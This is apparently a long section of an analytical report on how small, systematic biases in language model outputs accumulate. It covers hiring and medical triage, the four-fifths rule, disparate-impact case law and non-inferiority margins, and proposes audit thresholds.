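The signed average over many pairs shows whether a shift is systematic. Suppose replies to one group score b points too low on average, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. Over k replies, the total loss is about k × b, give or take s × √k. If b is 0.05 and s is 1, the typical chance variation in a single reply is 20 times the shift. Over 10,000 replies, the loss is 500 points, give or take 100.

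Random variation can still hurt individuals. If a model rates a patient as less urgent by chance, she is in as much danger as if it had done so because of her gender.

Even when a model gives a large number of replies, any one user may rarely encounter the shift. ChatGPT's different answers to Ashley and Anthony about "ece" projects affect only people who ask about such projects, and most of them may ask only once.

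### What a rate of 0.1% means

A rate of 0.1%, like the one OpenAI reported for harmful stereotypes, can sound trivial or alarming depending on how it is stated. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million people ten pieces of advice each per year, and 0.1% of those pieces contain a harmful mistake. That makes 100,000 harmful mistakes a year. If they are spread randomly across users, each user has about a 1% chance of getting at least one. If they always go to the same users, 10,000 people get harmful advice every time and everyone else gets none.

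The count can't show which of two models is better, because a company that doubles its customers doubles the count without making its model any worse. It also doesn't show whether the model is fair, because an average of 0.1% across two groups of equal size could mean 0.1% in each, or 0.2% in one and 0% in the other.

Sometimes the error rates of two groups differ by 0.1 percentage points, which means 1,000 extra mistakes per million replies for the group with the higher rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, that group faces twice the risk, but if they are 50% and 50.1%, the risks are almost the same.

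### One person a hundred times, or a hundred people once

Suppose a pricing tool for freelancers suggests prices 0.1% too low to one group of users. On a $1,000 job, that costs the freelancer $1. If a hundred freelancers each use the tool once, they lose $100 in total and nobody notices. If one freelancer uses it for a hundred unrelated jobs, she also loses $100, which is still minor.

Her loss is much larger if each new price starts from the last one. By the hundredth job, her price is 9.5% too low, and she has lost about $4,900 in total. If she checked the market rate after every tenth job and corrected her price, she would lose only about $550.

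Where the outcome is a success or a failure, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, give a formula for the gap between two groups after k repetitions:

gap = p_A^k − p_B^k

Here p_A and p_B are each group's chance of avoiding a bad outcome on one occasion. If these are 99% and 98%, the shares of people who avoid every bad outcome differ by 4.7 percentage points after 5 occasions and 17.4 points after 25.

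The gap peaks at about 25 points after roughly 70 repetitions, then falls to 5 points after 300, because by then almost everyone in both groups has had at least one bad outcome. The formula also treats a single bad outcome as decisive, which suits a dangerous medical error better than a job search, where one success is enough.

Suppose each application brings an offer 10% of the time for one group and 9% for the other. The gap in the share of people with at least one offer grows from 1 point to 4 points after ten applications, then shrinks to 0.4 points after fifty. The second group still loses something, because its members have to send about one more application on average to get a first offer.

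### Effects that fade or spread

*The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one campaign advertisement may barely affect a voter even if political communication as a whole largely determines what that voter believes, because one advertisement is a tiny share of a lifetime's exposure. Effects that last a long time make this more plausible. If each exposure has an effect of b, and a fraction f of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure, the total after k exposures is:

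total = b × (1 − f^k) / (1 − f)

Suppose each discouraging reply lowers a user's confidence by 0.01 points on a ten-point scale. After a hundred replies, the total loss is 0.63 points if 99% of the accumulated loss remains from one reply to the next, but only 0.02 points if half of it does.

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, about 59% of the difference in people's preference for moral rules remained after two weeks. If effects kept fading at that rate and people repeated the session every two weeks, the difference would level off at about 2.4 times the effect of one session. This estimate assumes each session has the same effect as the first, which nobody has tested.

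Anvari, Kievit and colleagues object in *Not all effects are indispensable* that psychologists now defend almost any small effect by arguing that it accumulates. They examined 48 citations of one influential defense of small effects. Thirty-one were used to justify a finding's importance, and none of the citing articles considered why the effect might not matter.

Several such reasons apply to chatbots. A user may get used to a cold tone and stop reacting to it. A user who notices that the advice is timid may ignore it. Mood also tends to return to its usual level, which may be why Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting effect of personal advice on well-being.

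Effects can also spread from one person to others. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment with 61 million Facebook users in which messages encouraging people to vote also affected the recipients' close friends. A chatbot that endorses one user's anger could likewise start a quarrel that involves a whole family. Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who calls a small effect important to name the mechanisms that would enlarge it and explain why opposing mechanisms would be weaker.

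### From a correlation to a count

Greenwald and colleagues were defending the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate groups, such as Black and White people, with ideas such as good and bad. One review of earlier studies found an average correlation of 0.236 between race IAT scores and behavior or judgments related to discrimination. A later review by critics of the test found an average of 0.148.

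To show that even the lower figure matters, Greenwald and colleagues used data on police stops in New York City. They calculated that if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the IAT instead of one above it, the difference between the numbers of Black and White people stopped would fall by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

This calculation assumes that lowering the scores would change whom officers stop. Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT, objects that a correlation doesn't establish that. The calculation also uses the variation in stops between precincts, which may differ from the variation between officers. The blog reports a 2019 estimate of 0.097 for the correlation, which would reduce the figure to about 6,500 stops.

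In a reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* concludes that IAT scores are poor predictors of discrimination under every method of analysis. Its subtitle describes the effects as having "unknown societal significance". That seems right for the police example, because multiplying an uncertain effect by a large population gives a large number that is just as uncertain.

The same paper by Greenwald and colleagues contains a better example of a small effect that matters. In a randomized trial, aspirin reduced the share of male doctors who had heart attacks from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of only 0.035. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the same effect among 46 million American men aged 50 or over would prevent about 420,000 heart attacks in five years. Random assignment shows that aspirin caused the reduction, and heart attacks are serious. But this estimate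 leaves out harms such as the bleeding aspirin can cause.

A paired audit of a chatbot is stronger than the IAT studies in one respect, because the auditor changes the prompt and can observe the effect on the reply. But unlike the aspirin trial, it usually doesn't measure outcomes for people.

### Small biases in promotion

The best-known evidence that small biases accumulate at work comes from a computer simulation that Martell, Lane and Emrich published in 1996. Valian (2005) describes it in *Beyond Gender Schemas*. The simulated company had eight levels, each of which started with equal numbers of men and women. A bias in favor of men explained 1% of the variation in promotion. After many rounds, men held 65% of the top positions.

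A bias can look smaller than it is when measured by the share of variation it explains, because the calculation squares the correlation. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel but explains four times as much of the variation in winnings. A bias that explains 1% of the variation in scores corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, or a Cohen's d of about 0.2. If the bias favors men and scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time.

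Funder and Ozer consider a correlation of 0.05 very small for a single event but potentially consequential over many events, if the estimate is reliable. The size of those consequences depends on what happens between events.

*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) reproduced the 1996 simulation and found that its result depends on several assumptions. The men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. The gap between men's and women's average ratings has to stay constant, and their ratings have to vary equally widely. Employees also have to leave at random, at a low and steady rate. When departures depended more on performance, the bias had less effect. Differences in how widely the two groups' ratings varied could often matter more than the gap between their averages.

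The effect of a small bias also depends on the size of the company. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) models companies in which women faced a 5% bias in ratings and random one-year delays. Women made up 6% of chief executives in companies with about 27,500 managers, but 16% in companies with about 760. Smaller companies have fewer rounds of competition between the bottom and the top, so the bias has fewer chances to operate.

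*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) replaced the general bias with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for successful projects. The average difference in credit was only 3%, but men came to dominate the upper levels. Frequent small biases had more effect than a rare large one. The rare bias gave men more of the special projects, which counted three times as much as ordinary ones.

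Women who reached the top of this simulated company had completed more successful projects than men at the same level. A real manager who compared their records might notice and correct the ratings, but the simulation promotes people only on their perceived promise. It therefore shows what small biases can do if nobody corrects them, but not how often they go uncorrected.

These simulations are a poor guide to what one chatbot will do over a career. Companies often replace their models within months, and a new model may be less biased, or biased in the other direction. The simulated result would apply only if successive models had the same bias for decades. Bias can accumulate faster when a model makes many decisions about the same person in a short time, or when its output at one stage becomes the input to the next.

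### One model used by many institutions

When many institutions rely on the same model, they tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about 65% of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but only one in 10 billion is rejected by all ten. If the lenders all use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, 10% of applicants are wrongly rejected by all ten lenders and the other 90% by none.

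An auditor who examined each lender separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases. Sharing a model also makes a small difference between groups more serious. If the shared model wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 11% of another, one more person in every hundred in the second group is rejected by every lender. Some variety greatly reduces this harm. If five lenders share a model and the other five decide independently, only one applicant in a million is wrongly rejected by all ten.

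Language models' answers vary between runs, so they are less uniform than this example. An applicant rejected at one bank might be accepted at another that uses the same model. Using different models may also help, since DeepSeek's triage ratings leaned against women and Nemotron's slightly against men. But some shifts are common to many models. Adding a positive emotion to a story raised the moral ratings of six of the seven models that Saim and Jiang tested, so changing suppliers might not remove that effect.

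Human decisions may be more biased than a shared model's, but the model can still leave far more people without a loan. Greenwald and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers called back fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Suppose loan officers wrongly reject 20% of one group's creditworthy applicants, while a shared model wrongly rejects 12%. Over ten applications, the officers make an average of two mistakes per person and the model makes 1.2. But if the officers decide independently, only about one applicant in 10 million is rejected all ten times, compared with 12% under the model, which rejects the same people each time.

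That comparison makes the loan officers look better than they are, because people share prejudices. Valian describes experiments in which men and women made the same biased judgments about women's leadership, and she attributes this to assumptions about gender that nearly everyone has learned. Loan officers also read the same credit files. A fair comparison would send the same applications to several people and several models, then measure each group's average error rate and count the applicants whom everyone in the group rejects.

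### Can tiny harms add up to a serious wrong?

The philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), supports the idea that the total effect of many small acts matters morally. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current reaching each of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave every victim in severe pain. Parfit argues that each torturer still acts wrongly, because together they cause great suffering.

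A company that buys a slightly biased model for one kind of decision resembles one of these torturers if other companies' decisions also disadvantage the same people. The model's developer has less of an excuse, because it supplies the bias in all of those decisions and can't say that its contribution is too small to notice.

But Parfit's victims each suffer terribly, so the case doesn't show that a tiny loss to each of many people is serious when nobody loses more than that. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a technician trapped by equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because no viewer's loss is comparable to his.

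On that view, being slightly cold to 10 million users, once each, could never be worse than failing to give one suicidal user a crisis line number. People who favor adding up losses reply that it seems better to let one person suffer a severe pain than to let a thousand people suffer a pain only slightly less severe. Repeating that comparison with ever milder pains and ever larger groups eventually implies that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's agony. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step is wrong, though every step looks reasonable.

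The objection to adding up trivial losses doesn't apply to a small risk of a grave loss. If a change to a model causes it to omit the crisis line's number from 0.1% of its replies to suicidal users, then a thousand out of a million such users don't get the number. Each of them may suffer a grave loss, even though the average loss is tiny. A small average shift in warmth could also hide cruel replies to a few people, so an auditor should read the worst replies as well as report the mean.

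Both sides of this dispute can agree that a developer should remove a slight coldness toward millions of people if it can do so easily. They disagree when its engineers have time to fix either that coldness or a rare failure that puts a few users in serious danger, but not both.

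## Thresholds in hiring and health care

An employer that uses a language model to score job applicants and a hospital that uses one to rank emergency patients could find the same small shift between two groups. The employer can compare the shift with a numerical rule that US agencies have used since 1978. The hospital's closest equivalent is the method medical researchers use to decide how much worse a new treatment can be than an old one and still be acceptable.

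### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations. It uses the *selection ratio*, one group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by that of the most favored group. If an employer interviews 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact.

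The 0.8 threshold has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against an employer if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. For example, a recruiting chatbot that answers women coldly might discourage some of them from applying, and the ratio would not include them. A ratio below 0.8 may not count against the employer if the numbers are small. An employer that hires 2 of 10 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.5, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. In such cases, agencies may look at how the same procedure worked elsewhere, which would be easy for a model that many employers use.

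An employer may keep a procedure with a low ratio if it has shown that the procedure is valid for the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

Agencies usually apply the rule to the whole selection process. Suppose applicants pass through three screens, and each has a ratio of 0.92 among those who reach it. Every screen passes the rule, but the overall ratio is 0.92³, or about 0.78, which fails. Conversely, if a later stage offsets a model's bias, agencies will not normally examine the model separately.

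### One shift at three cut-offs

Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve until a model lowers everyone in group B by 0.1 standard deviations. If the cut-off is c standard deviations above group A's average, the selection ratio is:

ratio = [1 − Φ(c + 0.1)] / [1 − Φ(c)]

Φ(c) is the share of a bell curve that lies below c.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Selection ratio | Places lost per 10,000 people in group B |
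|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 | 398 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 164 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 24 |

The model is equally biased in all three rows, but it fails the four-fifths rule only in the last. The ratio drops below 0.8 once the employer selects fewer than about 3.6% of group A, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its middle. The same small shift therefore removes a larger fraction of the people above a high cut-off than above a low one.

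Although the ratio worsens as the cut-off gets stricter, fewer people lose a place. The top-half cut-off passes the rule most easily, but group B loses about 17 times as many places under it as under the top-hundredth cut-off. An auditor should report both the ratio, which measures how much harder selection has become for a member of group B, and the count, which measures how many people the shift has affected.

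New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, another name for selection ratios. For tools that score applicants, under the city's 2023 rules, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In this example, the audit would report a ratio of about 0.92 even if the employer interviewed only the top 1% of applicants.

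The cut-off also limits what a model's developer can promise. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) decline to prescribe an 80% rule for general-purpose models, because fairness depends on a context the developer may not foresee. They instead recommend that developers and the companies using their models gather and disclose information. For example, a developer could report a score shift in standard deviations, but only the employer can turn it into a selection ratio.

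### How courts treat small gaps

In US employment law, a neutral practice has a *disparate impact* when it affects different groups unequally. In a lawsuit, the worker must first show that a practice has such an effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative with less impact.

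*Jones v. City of Boston* (First Circuit, 2016) concerned a police drug test on hair samples. Over 99% of White people and over 98% of Black people passed, a selection ratio of about 0.99. A lower court had dismissed the one-point difference as too small to matter. The appeals court decided that the four-fifths rule was not binding and that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first stage.

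The gap looks much larger when measured by failures, since a 2% failure rate is twice a 1% one. Ten of the Black people who tested positive lost a job, lost a job offer or were suspended without pay as a result.

According to Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*, both sides agreed that the disparity was 7.148 standard deviations. Courts use "standard deviations" here for what statisticians call standard errors, so the figure measures how unlikely the gap was to arise by chance, not how large it was.

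The court did not require a minimum size, arguing that a significance test already excludes many small impacts because detecting them takes large samples (quoted in Maatman and Riley, 2014). With pass rates of 99% and 98%, an employer would need about 1,130 people in each group before the gap became statistically significant.

That safeguard doesn't work for an audit of a language model, because an auditor can generate as many pairs as the budget allows. Anyone using the audit therefore has to judge the size of the shift directly. Whether a court would accept invented applicants as evidence about real ones is a separate question.

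In *Disparate Statistics* (2017), Tobia distinguishes two meanings of "practical significance" in these cases. A court may be asking whether the gap is large enough to matter, or whether the statistics are good evidence that a gap exists. Tobia argues that courts should not ask the first question at the first stage, since the law does not exempt small discriminatory effects. Other courts have disagreed. In 1993, the Fifth Circuit dismissed as trivial a difference of 4.5 percentage points, over four times the gap in Boston. Tobia counts three appeals courts against requiring practical significance, six for it and three without clear precedent, but warns that the disagreement may be narrower than these counts suggest because some of the six may have been asking the second question.

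In the middle row of the table, the gap between 10% and 8.4% is about 2.9 standard errors if each group has 5,000 applicants, which would be enough to meet the Boston court's standard. With 500 applicants in each group, the same gap is only 0.9 standard errors. An employer with few applicants could therefore use the same biased model without failing either test.

The outcome of the 2016 ruling depended on the third stage. The court accepted that the hair test was job-related, partly because its negative results were accurate for nearly everyone. But it found that a jury could favor the cheap alternative of keeping the hair test and giving urine tests only to people who failed it. An employer could similarly keep a model that is right about most applicants and add a second check for those it rejects.

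### The law at the end of 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing it. According to the order, the threat of lawsuits over unequal outcomes pushes employers to consider race when they hire. The Federal Trade Commission has since given up disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

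In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. A claimant has to show that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and name an equally effective alternative that would reduce them.

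The opinion does not amend Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that the opinion does not bind courts. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue. Barach cites a case against the software company Workday in which a court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide claim of age discrimination by screening software, although the four-fifths guidelines don't cover age.

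The EEOC may soon rescind its version of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rule would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The proposal is under review at the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring employers' EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports. Employers face a difficult choice about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

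The federal objection applies much more to demographic parity than to comparisons of paired responses. The order criticizes liability for unequal outcomes where everyone had an equal opportunity to succeed. If a model scores two identical applications differently because of the names on them, the applicants did not have an equal opportunity. A paired audit can also provide what the Justice Department wants from claimants, because it isolates the model's contribution to the gap and can test an alternative, such as removing names before scoring.

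Colorado also changed its rules, replacing its 2024 AI act in May 2026 before the act took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. xAI, the developer of Grok, had challenged it in court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026, according to LawFuel. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

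Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools for important decisions, explain unfavorable outcomes and offer human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law covers job applicants and that only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight.

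### The rule applied to a language model audit

In yes-or-no decisions in Vohra and Ravikiran's name-swapping audit, the success rate for applicants with typically Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for those with typically White names. If about half of all applicants succeeded, the selection ratio would be 0.996. The same gap would lower the ratio to the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 only if the success rate for White names were 1%.

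The ratings are harder to assess. Black names scored 0.047 points higher, so people with White names are the group at risk of a low ratio. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is about 0.09 standard deviations. The ratio would then be 0.93 for an employer that selects the top half, 0.84 for the top tenth and 0.78 for the top hundredth. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would be 0.88 even for the top hundredth.

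These ratios are only illustrations, because the rating gap combines hiring with lending and medical triage, and ratings on a five-point scale don't follow a smooth curve. They still show that, to apply the rule, an auditor needs the spread of the ratings and the employer's cut-off as well as the average rating gap.

A stricter standard than the four-fifths rule is reasonable for a paired audit. The rule compares real groups of applicants, whose qualifications may differ for reasons the employer didn't cause, so it has to allow for those differences. In a paired audit the qualifications are identical, so they can't explain any of the gap. A minimum ratio of 0.95 at the employer's actual cut-off would still leave room for imprecise measurement. It would allow a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations if the employer selects the top half of applicants, 0.03 for the top tenth and 0.02 for the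 top hundredth.

An auditor could test for shifts that small. If the two scores in each pair correlate at 0.9, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 standard deviations needs about 2,000 pairs for 80% power when there is no true shift.

### Finding the applicants who lost out

Human review on request would catch few of the errors that a small shift causes. In the top-tenth example, the employer rejects about 9,160 of every 10,000 applicants in group B, and 164 of them would have succeeded without the shift. An applicant can't tell from a rejection letter whether another name would have changed the result. If 2% of rejected applicants ask for a review, regardless of how close they came, reviewers will see about 183 cases, and probably only three of those will be among the 164.

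Checking scores just below the cut-off is more efficient. If the model lowers every score in group B by exactly 0.1 standard deviations, the 164 people are those in group B who miss the cut-off by less than that. Real shifts vary from person to person, so a reviewer would have to check a wider band.

Barach's tool searches for such cases by scoring each person again as if they belonged to the favored group. He tested it on a standard set of US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as selection for a job. Reviewing the 5% of decisions the tool ranked highest identified 55% of the people the scoring system had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

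This result may overstate how well the tool works, because Barach counts people as harmed if their outcome changes when the tool edits their attributes, so the tool's ranking and the correct answers come from the same edited scores. The scoring system also wasn't a language model. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the selection ratio considerably but not to parity, because features that look like merit were correlated with group membership.

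### Non-inferiority margins in medicine

A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Researchers use it when the new treatment has another advantage, such as a lower price or fewer side effects. They choose a margin M in advance, and the new treatment passes if the entire confidence interval for its difference from the standard lies above −M. An equivalence test also sets a limit on how much better the new treatment can be.

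Suppose a hospital's current model refers 90% of the patients who need a specialist, and a faster version refers 89%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points. The faster version passes if the hospital sets the largest acceptable drop at 3 points, but fails if it sets it at 2, because the interval includes drops of up to 2.5 points.

The choice between those margins depends partly on how much the current model helps. If nurses working without any model would refer 86% of these patients, the current model adds 4 points. With a margin of 4 points, a new version could pass even if it were no better than having no model. For this reason, trial designers usually require a new treatment to keep a large part of the standard treatment's benefit, often half. Keeping half the benefit here means a margin of 2 points, so the faster version fails.

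If the hospital compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose four updates in a row each lose 1 point. Large enough studies would find each update non-inferior with a margin of 2 points, but together the updates would lose 4 points, the model's entire benefit. The hospital should compare every new version with the same fixed reference, using the same cases.

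In a paired audit, the reply to the unedited case is the baseline, as the standard treatment is in a clinical trial. The auditor tests whether adding a detail, such as that the patient is homeless, makes the advice worse by more than the margin.

### Missed and unneeded referrals

A wrongly withheld referral can let a cancer spread until it is incurable. An unneeded referral takes some of the patient's time, causes some worry, may lead to a biopsy, and uses an appointment someone else could have had. Using a single margin for "wrong referrals" would mean treating these errors as equally serious.

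Missed referrals don't automatically need the smaller margin, however, because the error rates for missed and unneeded referrals apply to different numbers of people. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 patients need a referral, and a panel judges that missing one is 20 times as bad as making an unneeded one.

| Error rate that rises by 1 percentage point | Extra errors per 10,000 patients | Harm if a missed referral counts 20 times as much | Harm if it counts 200 times as much |
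|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, among the 200 who need a referral | 2 | 40 | 400 |
| Unneeded, among the other 9,800 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

If a missed referral is given 20 times the weight of an unneeded one, a one-point rise in unneeded referrals does more total harm than a one-point rise in missed referrals. At a weight of 200, the rise in missed referrals does about four times as much harm as the rise in unneeded ones. The two are equal at a weight of 49, because 49 patients don't need a referral for each one who does.

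Someone who agrees with Scanlon that many small burdens cannot outweigh one grave loss would reject this calculation and limit missed referrals separately. Both sides could accept two margins, such as at most 1 extra missed referral and 50 extra unneeded referrals per 10,000 patients. A panel of patients and clinicians would have to replace these example numbers with real ones.

The first margin, one extra missed referral among 200 patients, is a rise of 0.5 percentage points. If the targeted edit changes the decision in 3% of cases where a referral is right, a non-inferiority test that limits false passes to 2.5% needs about 9,400 such cases. A random sample would need about 470,000 patients to provide that many, so auditors would have to collect these cases deliberately.

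### What medical audits measure

To use these margins, an audit has to separate the two kinds of error and show that wording alone didn't cause the shift. Existing audits of language models meet these requirements to different degrees.

In Q-Pain, each refusal is a wrongly withheld treatment. GPT-3's gap of 1.8 percentage points between Black women and White men is equivalent to 180 more refusals per 10,000 patients for Black women. That would exceed any strict margin, though the study did not control for wording. The larger problem is that GPT-3's refusal probability was about 25% even for White men, so closing the gap at that level would still leave both groups with unacceptable care.

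The flip rates from MedPerturb combine both kinds of error. A flip from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" may leave a patient without needed care, while the opposite flip may lead to an unneeded visit. To separate these errors, an auditor would have to split the rate by direction and compare each answer with what clinicians recommend.

The triage audit by Young and Matthews is closer to what a hospital needs, because it reports the direction of each change and controls for the change of name. When two ratings differ, though, it doesn't establish which is right. If a woman is rated lower than a man and her rating is correct, the model has overrated the man, and the remedy would be to lower his rating.

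Historical records are a risky source of correct answers. Raman and colleagues cite research on medical models that underdiagnosed disease because they relied on measures such as past health care costs. If a group received too little care in the past, a model that withholds care from that group will match the records.

### From a clinician's empathy to a model's text

A shift in warmth needs a medical margin only if warmth affects patients' health. The evidence usually comes from studies of clinicians, and it is easy to overstate. Even if patients with chronic pain do better under doctors with high CARE scores, empathy may not be what relieves their pain. Patients who are recovering may rate their doctors more generously, and empathic doctors may also spend more time with patients or notice more symptoms. Only an experiment that randomly assigns patients to more or less empathic care can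 separate these explanations.

Even if a doctor's empathy improves health, much of the effect may not transfer to a chatbot. A patient who trusts a doctor may reveal an embarrassing symptom, agree to an examination and return for a second visit. A text-only model can encourage a patient to reveal the symptom but can't examine anyone. Its sympathy may also mean less to a patient who knows it doesn't come from a person.

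The parts that depend on words alone are more likely to transfer. In the experiment by Bergner and colleagues, people felt more heard after reading GPT-4o's replies than after reading professionals' replies. Feeling heard has some value in itself, but assuming a health benefit would be wrong, because Luettgau and colleagues found that 20-minute conversations about personal problems had no lasting effect on well-being.

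By a rough calculation, a typical shift in empathy might have only a small effect on pain. This assumes that making care more empathic by one standard deviation reduces pain by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the full effect carries over to text. A shift of 0.1 points on EPITOME, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, would then change pain by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-millimeter pain scale with a standard deviation of 25 millimeters, that is 0.8 millimeters, far below the 9 millimeters at which people with back pain report feeling slightly better.

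An auditor of a medical chatbot should also count how often colder replies omit a warning, a question about symptoms or advice to see a doctor. The auditor can apply the same strict margin to those omissions as to other missed care, and allow a wider margin for a shift in tone alone.

### Two borderline shifts

The table compares hiring with emergency triage. The margins in the last row are proposals, based on the reasoning above.

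| | Hiring | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | An interview or job that a qualified applicant loses | Urgent care that a patient receives too late |
| Severity | Lost income, and more if it happens repeatedly | From a longer wait to death |
| Reversibility | The applicant can apply elsewhere, unless other employers use the same model | Often none, though staff can correct an unneeded urgent rating |
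| Human review | Recruiters may never see rejected applications | A nurse normally sees the patient but may follow the model's rating |
| Number affected | 164 per 10,000 in the top-tenth example | Up to 240 per 10,000 women for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Defensible margin | A selection ratio of at least 0.95 at the real cut-off, when only the name changes | At most 1 extra serious harm and 50 unneeded urgent ratings per 10,000 patients |

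Suppose a model lowers one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and an employer interviews the top tenth of applicants. The resulting selection ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule but fails the stricter margin of 0.95. The employer should try removing names and other irrelevant clues to group membership, then repeat the audit. This takes little work and removes no valid information. If the ratio is still below 0.95, the employer should stop using the scores to reject people automatically.

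DeepSeek's triage result is borderline. Across 9,346 pairs, the model rated the woman as less urgent more often than the man, by a net 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.36 points. If a hospital set a margin of 5 points, the model would pass a test that allows a 5% error rate, because the upper limit on the difference would be 4.97 points. At the 2.5% rate common in drug trials, the limit would be 5.08 points and the model would fail.

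Neither result is a good measure of harm to patients, because a change from level 4 to level 5 counts as much as one from level 2 to level 3. The share of patients rated urgent differed by 2.4 percentage points. Suppose this whole gap consists of women who need urgent care but aren't rated urgent, or 240 per 10,000. If waiting would seriously harm one in 50 of them, that is 4.8 serious harms per 10,000. A nurse who corrected three quarters of the mistakes would reduce this to 1.2, still above the proposed margin of 1, while correcting nine tenths would reduce it to about 0.5.

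The decision therefore depends on how often nurses overrule the model, which an audit of the model alone can't measure. A hospital could measure this by having nurses assess test cases with and without the model's rating. It should run this test before using the model on patients, and word the ratings as nurses will see them on screen, because clinicians in the experiment by Adam and colleagues followed biased recommendations but not biased flags.

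Removing the patient's gender is a worse option than removing an applicant's name, because gender can matter to a diagnosis. The hospital could instead have the model rate each case twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and keep the more urgent rating. Both versions of a case would then get the same rating, but the ratings of about 8% of women and 4% of men would rise. If more than 50 per 10,000 of those changes were unneeded urgent ratings, this method would exceed the second margin and make other patients wait longer.
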